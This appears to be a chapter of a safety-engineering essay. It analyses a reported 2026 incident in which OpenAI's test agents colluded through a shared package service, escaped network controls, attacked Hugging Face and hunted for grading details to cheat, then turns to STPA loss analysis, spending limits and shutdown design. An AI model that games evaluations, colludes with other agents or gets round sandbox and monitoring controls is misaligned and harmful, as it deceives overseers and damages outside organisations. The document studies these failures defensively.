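Two accounts of the incident appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers the systems and the response. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days at OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 records of agents' reasoning and actions. METR's investigation did not cover how effective the safeguards were, so the discussion of the controls below relies on OpenAI's own account.

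OpenAI intended its network controls to address unauthorised or uncontrolled outbound traffic, connections to prohibited destinations, and too little visibility into what a model did on the network. Each agent worked in a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer. Many tasks needed ordinary software packages. OpenAI didn't want the sandboxes to download these from the public internet, so it ran a package service, Artifactory, inside its research environment. Artifactory could reach the internet on the agents' behalf.

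Like the cockpit door, the package service was a safeguard that became part of the danger it was supposed to reduce. It reduced direct contact between the agents and the internet, but many agents used it with the same login, and METR understands that the software wasn't designed to keep its users' activities apart. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file left a note in the service asking whether another agent had it. Other agents found notes like this and began to write their own. The agents also exploited flaws in the service to reach the internet.

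METR found that from 8 to 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been looking mainly for information on how OpenAI would score their tests, so that they could cheat. Many had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI, no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

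### Early signs that nobody connected

People at OpenAI saw parts of the problem several times before the attack.

| Date | What they saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team noticed an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know the board existed |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to a test in which agents were using the package service as a message board | The on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
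| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents put the service out of action, and responders found that agents had gained an administrator's powers over it | OpenAI took the service offline, closed the known routes, rebuilt it, and resumed testing on 7 July |

On 8 July, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt service and set up a new message board there. The repair had removed specific flaws and the shared login, but it left many agents connected to one service that could reach the internet. Responders had treated the July outage as a break-in. Someone who connected it with the late-May observation would have had reason to ask why agents in separate tests were working together.

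OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. This is a more useful explanation than a lack of information, because the responders on 27 June had already found both the message board and its connection to the test. OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff thought the test could continue, though odd behaviour may have seemed normal in a test of hacking ability.

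OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This probably makes the monitors look better than they are, because the company improved them using what it learned from the investigation. Even if the claim is right, an alert would have helped only if someone had stopped the test, and on 27 June an alert led to the opposite decision. OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule addresses the June mistake more directly than a better monitor would.

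### A weak control and an unlisted interaction

Unauthorised network access was among the risks that OpenAI's controls were meant to address, so the threat behind the attack had been listed. The agents got out because a control for that threat was too weak. A service with no usable route to the internet would have kept them in.

The risks that OpenAI gives for its network controls don't include agents in separate tests finding each other through a shared service and pooling their work. The company intended most agents to stay isolated from one another, so somebody had presumably considered contact between them undesirable. But the risk seems not to have been entered in a register, where it would have needed a control, a test and a person responsible for it.

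Each of these threats needs its own control. If OpenAI had only blocked the route to the internet, the agents could still have exchanged answers inside the research environment and spoiled the test results. Some agents might still have escaped if OpenAI had only kept them apart, since on 9 July one agent got past the network controls, apparently on its own. However, METR thinks the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

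The limit on internet access and the separation between agents also had a common cause of failure. Both depended on the package service, so agents that misused it could defeat both controls. The agents found this weakness because they kept looking. It corresponds to the 5% of cases in the shop example that get past every filter.

OpenAI's technical report concludes that each security objective needs "multiple, overlapping, and independent" controls for preventing, detecting and limiting harm. It also warns that agents can combine weaknesses into routes that people may miss when they assess each weakness separately. The new design applies network isolation separately at the sandbox and at the surrounding infrastructure, and adds controls meant to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits.

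These layers are more independent than the old ones, but an outsider can't tell by how much. The same staff may configure both, so one mistaken belief about how a service works could weaken both. OpenAI also plans to use its own models to search for weaknesses in its controls. This search will probably find many flaws quickly. But if the searching model is less capable than the next model OpenAI tests, the new model may find a route the search overlooked. The company could reduce this shared weakness by having outside people and models test the same controls.

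### Types of interaction between agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, distinguishes three ways a group of agents can fail. The examples in the table adapt them to the furniture trade.

| Failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents with the same goal fail to work together | The shop's assistant and the courier's agent each assume that the other has told the customer about a delay |
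| Conflict | Agents with different goals fail to cooperate | Agents for two shops reserve far more oak than they need, to keep it from each other |
| Collusion | Agents cooperate where people don't want them to | Pricing agents at rival shops learn not to undercut each other |

Each assistant in these examples could be serving its owner faithfully. Hammond and colleagues point out that aligning every agent with its owner doesn't prevent conflict when the owners' interests differ. So a shop that tests its assistant thoroughly, but only in isolation, will miss some of the ways it can cause harm.

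The OpenAI incident comes closest to collusion, although the agents weren't competing in a market. They cooperated when OpenAI wanted them to work separately.

The report also describes seven *risk factors* that make such failures more likely. Several concern the agents themselves, including private information, difficulty making trustworthy commitments, and competitive pressures that favour bad habits. Others appear only in a group. Small changes in how agents are connected can greatly change what the group does, and agents that adapt to each other can fall into feedback loops. A group may also acquire abilities or goals that no member has alone. The last is security, since agents can attack together and a break-in at one can spread to others.

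The number of agents matters because behavior too rare to show up in a small test can still appear in a large deployment. Suppose one agent in a thousand would look for a forbidden way to communicate. A tester who tries 50 agents separately has a 95% chance of seeing none do so. If the company then runs 10,000 agents on a shared service, about ten of them will look for a channel, and any one that succeeds can leave a message for all the others. These figures are invented, but METR reports that OpenAI's tests launched tens of thousands of agents.

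Copies of the same model also tend to make the same choices. METR looked at 533 agents that were active on the message board during the attack and had been there for at least four hours beforehand. More than 90% quickly joined in. They were also reading each other's messages, so this doesn't prove that they would all have made the same choice separately. Some agents refused, including one quoted by OpenAI that called the hacking "clearly unethical". Still, a company that runs many copies of a model shouldn't expect their judgements to be independent.

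Hammond and colleagues recommended in February 2025 that developers test groups of agents for dangerous abilities such as collusion and overriding safeguards. This was the kind of unlisted threat, described earlier, that other people already knew about, so a register could have included it.

The wording of the entry would have mattered. Inside Privacy's *Singapore issues governance and security guidance for agentic AI* summarises a framework that lists the risk that agents working in parallel may compete or coordinate in unintended ways, causing bottlenecks or conflicting actions. That describes the 4 July outage quite well, but it doesn't cover the possibility that the agents might coordinate against another company. A team with only this entry could have restored the service and considered the matter closed. The British planners' entry for a mild SARS-like disease had the same defect.

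### Who could keep a register across organisations

The incident involved at least five organisations: OpenAI, Hugging Face, the cloud company Modal, a storage company that OpenAI doesn't name, and JFrog, the developer of the flawed package service. The agents used a customer's application at Modal and an account at the storage company. No single organisation could see the whole sequence from its own records.

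Hugging Face disclosed an attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face logins among files that OpenAI's agents had collected. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the logins after the attack, and that OpenAI's package service and the same storage account appeared in its investigation. The companies could recognise that they were investigating the same incident only by comparing these details.

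By then the attack on Hugging Face was over, so making the connection earlier would not have prevented it. But agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July. If OpenAI had asked on 17 July whether its tests could be the source, it might have stopped them two days earlier.

A register across organisations could help people ask that question. It could record which services an organisation's agents can reach, which of those services other organisations' agents also use, and whom to call at any hour if something goes wrong. It wouldn't need every company's private list of threats, which few companies would share and which would help attackers. Forty organisations with one agent each form 780 pairs of agents, but if they share five services, a list of who uses which service needs at most 200 entries.

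No organisation is the obvious keeper. A company that supplies a model or a shared service has the best view of its customers, but it has a commercial reason to play down problems and can't see its competitors' systems. An industry association could cover competitors, but it would depend on its members to report embarrassing facts. A government body could require answers and keep them confidential, but it might be slow, and agents operate across borders. Companies might trust an independent research organisation more, but it can't compel them to answer.

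A workable arrangement would probably divide the job between the operators of shared services and a public body. The operators could keep the list of connections, since they need most of it anyway to bill customers and control access. The public body could collect reports of unexpected behaviour from all the operators and look for patterns. No evidence yet shows that this would work for AI, so it would be sensible to start with a few large developers and the services they share.

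Sceptics can reply that such a register is unnecessary if companies report their incidents. Reports describe things that happened, whereas a register of possible interactions could fill up with guesses. Reports also take less work to maintain. The published accounts of the July attack partly support this view, because any company that runs agents can now read how a shared service became a message board and check its own services.

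The timing of the technical report is less encouraging, since it appeared five weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) said on 24 July that OpenAI had promised the report without giving a date. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Five weeks isn't slow for such a complicated investigation, but other companies were running agents throughout that time.

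The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes how a narrower investigation could make the basic facts public sooner than a full one. METR acknowledges that a full investigation, which would trace misbehaviour back to the training that encouraged it, could take weeks or months. A rule could therefore require a short first account within days and allow longer for the rest.

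Reporting that depends on a company's goodwill can also be influenced by the wish to keep it. OpenAI invited METR in and could remove non-public information from METR's account. METR states that, except where it notes otherwise, the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. But it also says it worried that a harsh account might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators again, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its findings. An investigator with a legal right of access would have less reason for this worry.

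The more serious problem is deciding what counts as an incident. On 6 July, OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw that its agents had exploited in the package service. Software companies have an established practice for reporting flaws, and here it worked within days. Nobody had a similar practice for reporting that agents in separate tests had begun to cooperate. As far as OpenAI knew, no outsider had suffered any harm, so a rule that covered only harmful incidents would not have required a report.

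Incident reporting is enough if it includes such near misses and somebody compares reports from different organisations, which amounts to keeping a register. The furniture shop can begin with a single page listing the outside systems its assistant deals with, what each one might do with a wrong message, and a telephone number for the people who can switch it off.

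## Controls justified by a loss instead of a threat

A team can also choose controls by starting from *losses*, the outcomes that the system's owner will not accept, instead of from threats. It then asks how the system could reach each loss, whatever the cause.

Suppose the furniture shop lets its assistant pay suppliers' bills. A team that starts from threats might list a forged bill, a hidden instruction and a mistyped account number, then look for a control for each. The owner could instead start from a loss she won't accept, which is the shop paying someone it doesn't owe. If she lets the assistant pay only into accounts she has approved, that control guards against all three threats and some that nobody has listed.

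Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, argue for shifting the analysis from the threat that triggers a loss to the structure that let the system become vulnerable. The shop's owner has little influence over who sends her forged bills, but she decides which accounts the assistant can pay.

NIST's *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022) likewise defines security by the loss of things people value. The causes it covers include attacks, human errors, faulty components and natural disasters. An unauthorised refund counts as a security problem under this definition, although STRIDE has no category for it.

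### Losses and hazards

The best-known method of this kind is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains that it covers accidents in which no part of a system has failed, as well as those that start with a failed part. In one example, a car rental company tried to prevent theft by fitting a device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When customers took the cars on ferries in Washington State, the ferries' movement triggered the device, and tow trucks had to remove the cars.

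STPA has four steps. In the first, the team asks who has a stake in the system, what each of them values, and what losing it would mean. For the payments, the shop might write down three losses:

- L1: The shop loses money.
- L2: The shop can't get timber.
- L3: The shop can't pay its staff.

"The shop loses money to fraud" would be too narrow, because a loss shouldn't name its cause.

The team then lists the *hazards*, which in STPA are states of the system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. The shop has three of these too:

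- H1: Money that the shop doesn't owe leaves its account (L1).
- H2: A supplier's bill stays unpaid after its due date (L2).
- H3: The account holds less than the next payroll (L3).

The team turns each hazard into a rule that forbids it. H1 becomes "no money may leave the account unless the shop owes it". The team also needs a rule for when the first one fails, such as "if money the shop doesn't owe leaves the account, the shop must find out while the bank can still stop the payment". Leveson and Thomas suggest listing no more than seven to ten hazards, so that people can review the whole list and notice what is missing.

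### Who commands whom

In the second step the team draws the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom and what information comes back. (In STPA, a "control action" is a command, which isn't necessarily a safeguard.) The shop's diagram, written as a table, is short.

| Who or what gives the command | Command | Information that comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Sets the rules for payments | Monthly accounts |
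| Manager | Approves large payments; pauses the assistant | The assistant's evening list |
| Assistant | Orders payments | Confirmations from the bank |
| Bank's computer | Moves the money | The new balance |

As the table shows, everything the manager knows about the payments from day to day comes from the assistant, so she has no reason to pause a payment that the assistant leaves off its list. The shop can fix this flaw by having the bank text her after each payment.

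### Four kinds of unsafe command

The third step is to ask how each command could lead to a hazard. STPA gives four possibilities, shown here for two of the shop's commands.

| | The assistant orders a payment | The manager pauses the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Needed, but nobody gives it | It doesn't pay the timber bill by the due date (H2) | She doesn't pause it while it is paying false bills (H1) |
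| Given, but harmful | It pays a bill that the shop has already paid (H1) | She pauses it while it is cancelling a wrong payment (H1) |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | It pays ten bills two weeks early, just before payday (H3) | She pauses it after the money has gone (H1) |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Its weekly payment for storage goes on after the contract ends (H1) | She leaves it paused during her holiday (H2) |

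Each entry has to include the circumstances, because paying a bill is harmful only in some of them. A threat register can easily omit a problem like the ten early payments, which leave the staff without wages even though every bill is genuine and nobody has attacked the shop.

Leveson and Thomas call the four kinds of unsafe command provably complete, but this applies only to the ways a given command can be unsafe. A team can still forget a command or miss the circumstances in which one does harm.

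### From unsafe commands to controls

In the last step the team asks why someone would give an unsafe command, and why a system might carry out a proper command badly or not at all. The answers are *loss scenarios*. The assistant could pay a bill twice for several reasons:

- The manager has already paid it by phone, and the assistant can't see her payments.
- The bank's confirmation arrives late, so the assistant treats the first attempt as a failure and tries again.
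- The supplier's reminder has a new reference number, and the assistant takes it for a new bill.
- A thief sends a copy of the bill with his own account number.

The analysis considers the thief only at this point, as one more source of bad information. On the second question, the assistant might order the right payment, but the bank might send it to an account the supplier has closed.

All four reasons for paying twice call for the same control. A separate program could check each payment the assistant sends to the bank and pass it on only if it matches an unpaid delivery and goes to the supplier's usual account. The program would have to read the bank's own records, or it would miss payments the manager makes by phone.

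*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses STPA to derive such rules for a calendar agent. In its example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in its email to colleagues, even though nobody attacked it and each tool worked.

The loss of privacy leads them to a rule that an email must leave out anything private to people other than its recipient. The other guests' interest in prompt news leads them to another, that the agent must email every guest after each change. The shop could adapt the scheme's four kinds of rule by forbidding payments to unknown accounts, requiring a message to the manager after every payment, allowing small matched payments without asking, and asking her about the rest. Something outside the agent enforces the rules,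 so they don't depend on the agent's willingness to follow them.

Doshi and colleagues checked their rules in a formal model, using a program that tries every sequence of steps up to a set length. The program quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the rules still let the agent move meetings and notify people. This is good evidence that the rules are consistent, but it comes from a model, not a working agent. The result also depends on correct labels, because the rules let a private appointment through if someone has marked it as public.

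### STPA at an AI company

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to an AI company whose researchers use an agent they don't fully trust. The analysis begins with six losses and 18 hazards, then follows one loss, the theft of the company's intellectual property, through four unsafe commands.

It finds very different kinds of causes. Staff see a warning but put off a shutdown because the research is urgent, and the security team lacks the authority to insist. A software bug makes a safeguard ineffective, and nobody can check whether it works. A human reviewer approves something suspicious because the agent is persuasive. A team that looked only for technical faults would probably find only the software bug.

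A year after the delayed shutdown, OpenAI's on-call staff similarly advised that a test did not need to stop, although the causes may have differed. For every system with an off switch, STPA requires a team to ask what would happen if the shutdown came too late.

The demonstration is not fully independent of threats, because Mylius took the 18 hazards from an existing threat model. Some of those hazards describe a particular method the agent might use, and by Leveson and Thomas's standard these are causes, which belong in the last step. Mylius also compares the results with a sketch of a safety case that was not meant to be exhaustive, and accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes.

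*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes how the developers of a tool that uses a language model to perform STPA applied STPA to the tool itself. One hazard they found was that the tool could email a report with unresolved errors. The analysis produced 29 principles, each tied to a specific place in the software that enforces it. An engineer can therefore check whether each safeguard is in place, but not yet whether it works well enough.

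### Does STPA find more than other methods?

Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found, plus many more, and took much less time. They give no figures, and both have spent years promoting the method.

Mylius cites a trial of STPA at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects, and catching these at the start "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This suggests that STPA can be worth the time it takes, but the trial had no comparison group using a different method for the same amount of time.

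A fair comparison would give several teams the same system but different methods, then count the causes each team missed, its wrong answers and the hours it spent. The STRIDE study counted these for a single method. Wrong answers need counting because a method that produces twice as many scenarios is no improvement if most of the extra ones couldn't happen.

### Controls that work against many causes

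An analysis that starts from losses tends to favour controls that act late, at a step many causes must go through to produce a loss. Five such controls are common, and each can fail in a different way.

*Least privilege* is easiest to apply if a system denies everything that its rules don't explicitly permit, as NIST recommends. The assistant can then pay the timber supplier but not a stranger, and it can't add the stranger to the list of permitted payees. This protection disappears if anyone who emails the manager can get her to add a new account.

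A *spending limit* caps the damage. Suppose the bank lets the assistant spend $500 in any 24 hours. Something goes wrong when the manager leaves at six on Friday evening, and she notices at nine on Monday morning. In those 63 hours the assistant can spend the limit three times, so

largest loss = $500 × 3 = $1,500

A limit of $500 per payment would be much weaker, because 100 payments of $499 come to $49,900. The bank also has to enforce the limit, because if it is only a line in the assistant's instructions, whatever causes the false payments may also cause the assistant to ignore it. Even then, the limit does not prevent payment of a larger false bill that the manager approves herself.

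*Shutdown* requires more than switching the assistant off. If the manager switches it off after it orders a payment but before it records the order, the assistant may pay again when she switches it back on. Payments already scheduled at the bank will still go out. NIST therefore pairs *protective failure*, which includes detecting that a system is in an insecure state and halting it safely if necessary, with *protective recovery*, which means returning it to a secure state. For the shop, a safe halt includes cancelling the scheduled payments.

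Backups help when an agent destroys records, as Replit's coding tool did. But if the agent can write to the backup, the same mistake can destroy both copies. A backup also can't bring back money that has left the account or make a leaked address private again.

*Rehearsed recovery* tests the other four. Once a year, the shop could switch off the assistant without warning, restore the previous night's records on another computer, and pay that day's bills by hand. The shop might find that only the manager knows the bank password, much as Clone Systems found that only one person could report a vulnerability.

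### Fukushima and the portable pumps

The nuclear industry learned the value of such controls from a disaster. Its engineers traditionally design a plant against specified worst cases, called *design-basis* events, such as the largest earthquake and the highest flood they think they have to consider. The plant's safety systems must cope with all of these events, but not necessarily with anything worse.

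The original worst case for the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan was a 3.1-metre tsunami, based on one that crossed the Pacific from Chile in 1960. By 2009, the operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had raised its estimate to 6.1 metres. Reactors 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 metres above the sea, which seemed to leave a comfortable margin.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant's power lines. The three reactors that were running shut down automatically, and diesel generators started powering the cooling systems. About 50 minutes later a tsunami of roughly 14 metres flooded the site. Most of the generators and much of the electrical switchgear were in basements, so the flood disabled most of the backup power at once. The backups shared a weakness, as the shop's two filters did. An air-cooled generator at reactor 6 survived, and the operators used it to keep reactors 5 and 6 safe.

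A reactor still produces heat after it shuts down. Workers at the other reactors powered their instruments with car batteries and pumped in water with fire engines, but they couldn't restore cooling in time. Fuel melted in three reactors, hydrogen explosions wrecked the area around them, and more than 100,000 people left their homes.

Better threat analysis might have prevented the Fukushima Daiichi accident. In 2008 TEPCO's staff received a calculation that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, and the company decided to have the question studied further. The Onagawa plant, which was closer to the earthquake, stood almost 15 metres above the sea and shut down safely.

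TEPCO could have prepared for a loss of power at Fukushima Daiichi from any cause, without having to estimate the size of a tsunami. Japanese regulators had considered such a loss but set it aside because their guidelines assumed that someone would soon repair the power lines or the generators. So people who start from a loss instead of a threat can still rely on a convenient assumption.

American plants already had to survive a blackout, but usually for only a few hours. In March 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered them to prepare for losing all alternating current and their normal source of cooling water at the same time, after an external event worse than the plant's design basis. It did not specify the event. The industry's response was a programme called FLEX, short for "diverse and flexible coping strategies", which has three stages:

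1. The operators use what is already installed, such as batteries and pumps driven by the reactor's own steam.
2. They connect portable pumps and generators that the plant keeps on site.
3. They bring in more equipment from outside, including from two national centres in Memphis and Phoenix that can deliver within 24 hours.

The same portable pump can cool a reactor after a flood, an earthquake or a storm. But the pump must first survive the event, so each plant still has to work out which hazards could destroy the pump's storage building or block the road from it. When the commission made the requirements permanent in 2019, a majority removed a proposed general duty to protect the equipment against newly estimated floods and earthquakes, and left the matter to be decided plant by plant.

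No American plant has since had an accident like Fukushima's, so the evidence that FLEX would work comes mainly from drills and inspections. But FLEX does show how loss analysis and threat analysis can be combined. Its designers decided they needed a pump by considering the loss, and chose where to put it based on the threats.

### Whether "any loss of control" is a threat

GovTech requires every control to map to an entry in the register, which makes such a pump hard to justify. An organisation might try to satisfy this rule by adding "any loss of control" as a threat. That entry would cover the off switch, the backups and the spending limit, but it would also cover almost any other safeguard, so it would be as useless as the overly broad links described earlier.

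If the organisation rejects the entry, general-purpose controls can still satisfy the rule. The shop can link its spending limit to the forged bill and the double payment, but the limit then seems hardly worth having because the matching program already deals with those threats.

Suppose the listed threats would still cost the shop $100 a year after matching, and the limit would prevent half of that. It saves $50 and costs $300 in delays, so a manager who counts only listed threats will remove it. Now suppose that the account holds $60,000 and some unlisted failure could empty it. With the limit, the shop would lose $1,500 instead, a saving of $58,500. The limit is worth keeping if

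yearly chance of such a failure > ($300 − $50) ÷ $58,500 ≈ 0.43%

or about once in 230 years. The figures are invented, and the owner can't know the true chance. But she only has to judge whether it is above or below 0.43%, and with a new kind of agent in charge of the account, few owners would be confident that it is below.

The team can solve this by stating the loss of control more exactly. Leveson and Thomas advise against hazards such as "the aircraft experiences an unsafe state", because the team still has to say what would make the state unsafe. "Any loss of control" has the same problem. For the shop's assistant, it could mean at least three things: the assistant keeps paying after the manager has told it to stop, spends more than the owner has authorised, or makes payments that the manager can't see.

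These are hazards rather than threats in the strict sense, because they don't describe how the harm comes about. Each still rules out some controls. The spending limit addresses the second but not the first, and the bank's text messages address only the third. These hazards are a better answer to the argument from incompleteness than a vague entry in the register would be.

### Letting a control trace to either

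An organisation could therefore relax GovTech's rule and let each control trace either to a specific threat or, through a specific hazard, to a loss. The filter for planted instructions would trace to a threat, and the spending limit would trace to the shop losing money. The organisation would still have to remove any control that traces to neither, unless there was a better reason to keep it.

One objection is that a terrible loss can justify any expense. If the loss is the end of the business, the owner can always justify buying one more safeguard. STPA makes this worse because, by design, it covers the worst case without estimating how likely it is.

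NIST says a system should meet a minimum level of security and beyond that be "as secure as reasonably practicable". An owner can stop when a further improvement would require a disproportionate sacrifice of money, time or performance. This is sensible, but NIST admits that the judgement is subjective, and two owners could disagree widely about it. The spending-limit calculation helps because it reduces the disagreement to one number. If a second off switch costs $5,000 a year and could save at most $1,500, it isn't worth buying even if the failure happens every year.

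Another objection is that losses are harder to test against than threats. An engineer can test a control against a hidden instruction by sending one, but she can't work out what to send from "the shop loses money" alone. NIST points out that no observation can establish that an arbitrary system is secure, although people can observe that a system is insecure.

The objection holds for the loss but mostly not for the control. Testing a filter requires a good collection of attacks, which will never be complete. The engineer can test the spending limit without tricking the assistant, by ordering a $501 payment herself through every route the assistant could use and checking whether the bank refuses it. Shutdown is harder to test, because she can time how fast the assistant stops but can't check whether the manager would notice the trouble on a Sunday. The shop should therefore record the exact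 limit and its test beside each control that traces to a loss, as it does for the others.

Lists of losses can have gaps too. They are shorter than lists of threats, so a missing entry is easier to spot, but mostly by people whose own losses are already listed. All six losses in Mylius's example belong to the AI company, although Mylius notes that a full analysis might include other people's. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, much of the harm fell on a company outside the test. The shop's three losses are also all its own. Before settling the list, the owner could ask a customer and the timber supplier which outcomes they would not accept. The customer might mention the card number that the shop keeps on file, which the assistant can also use to pay.
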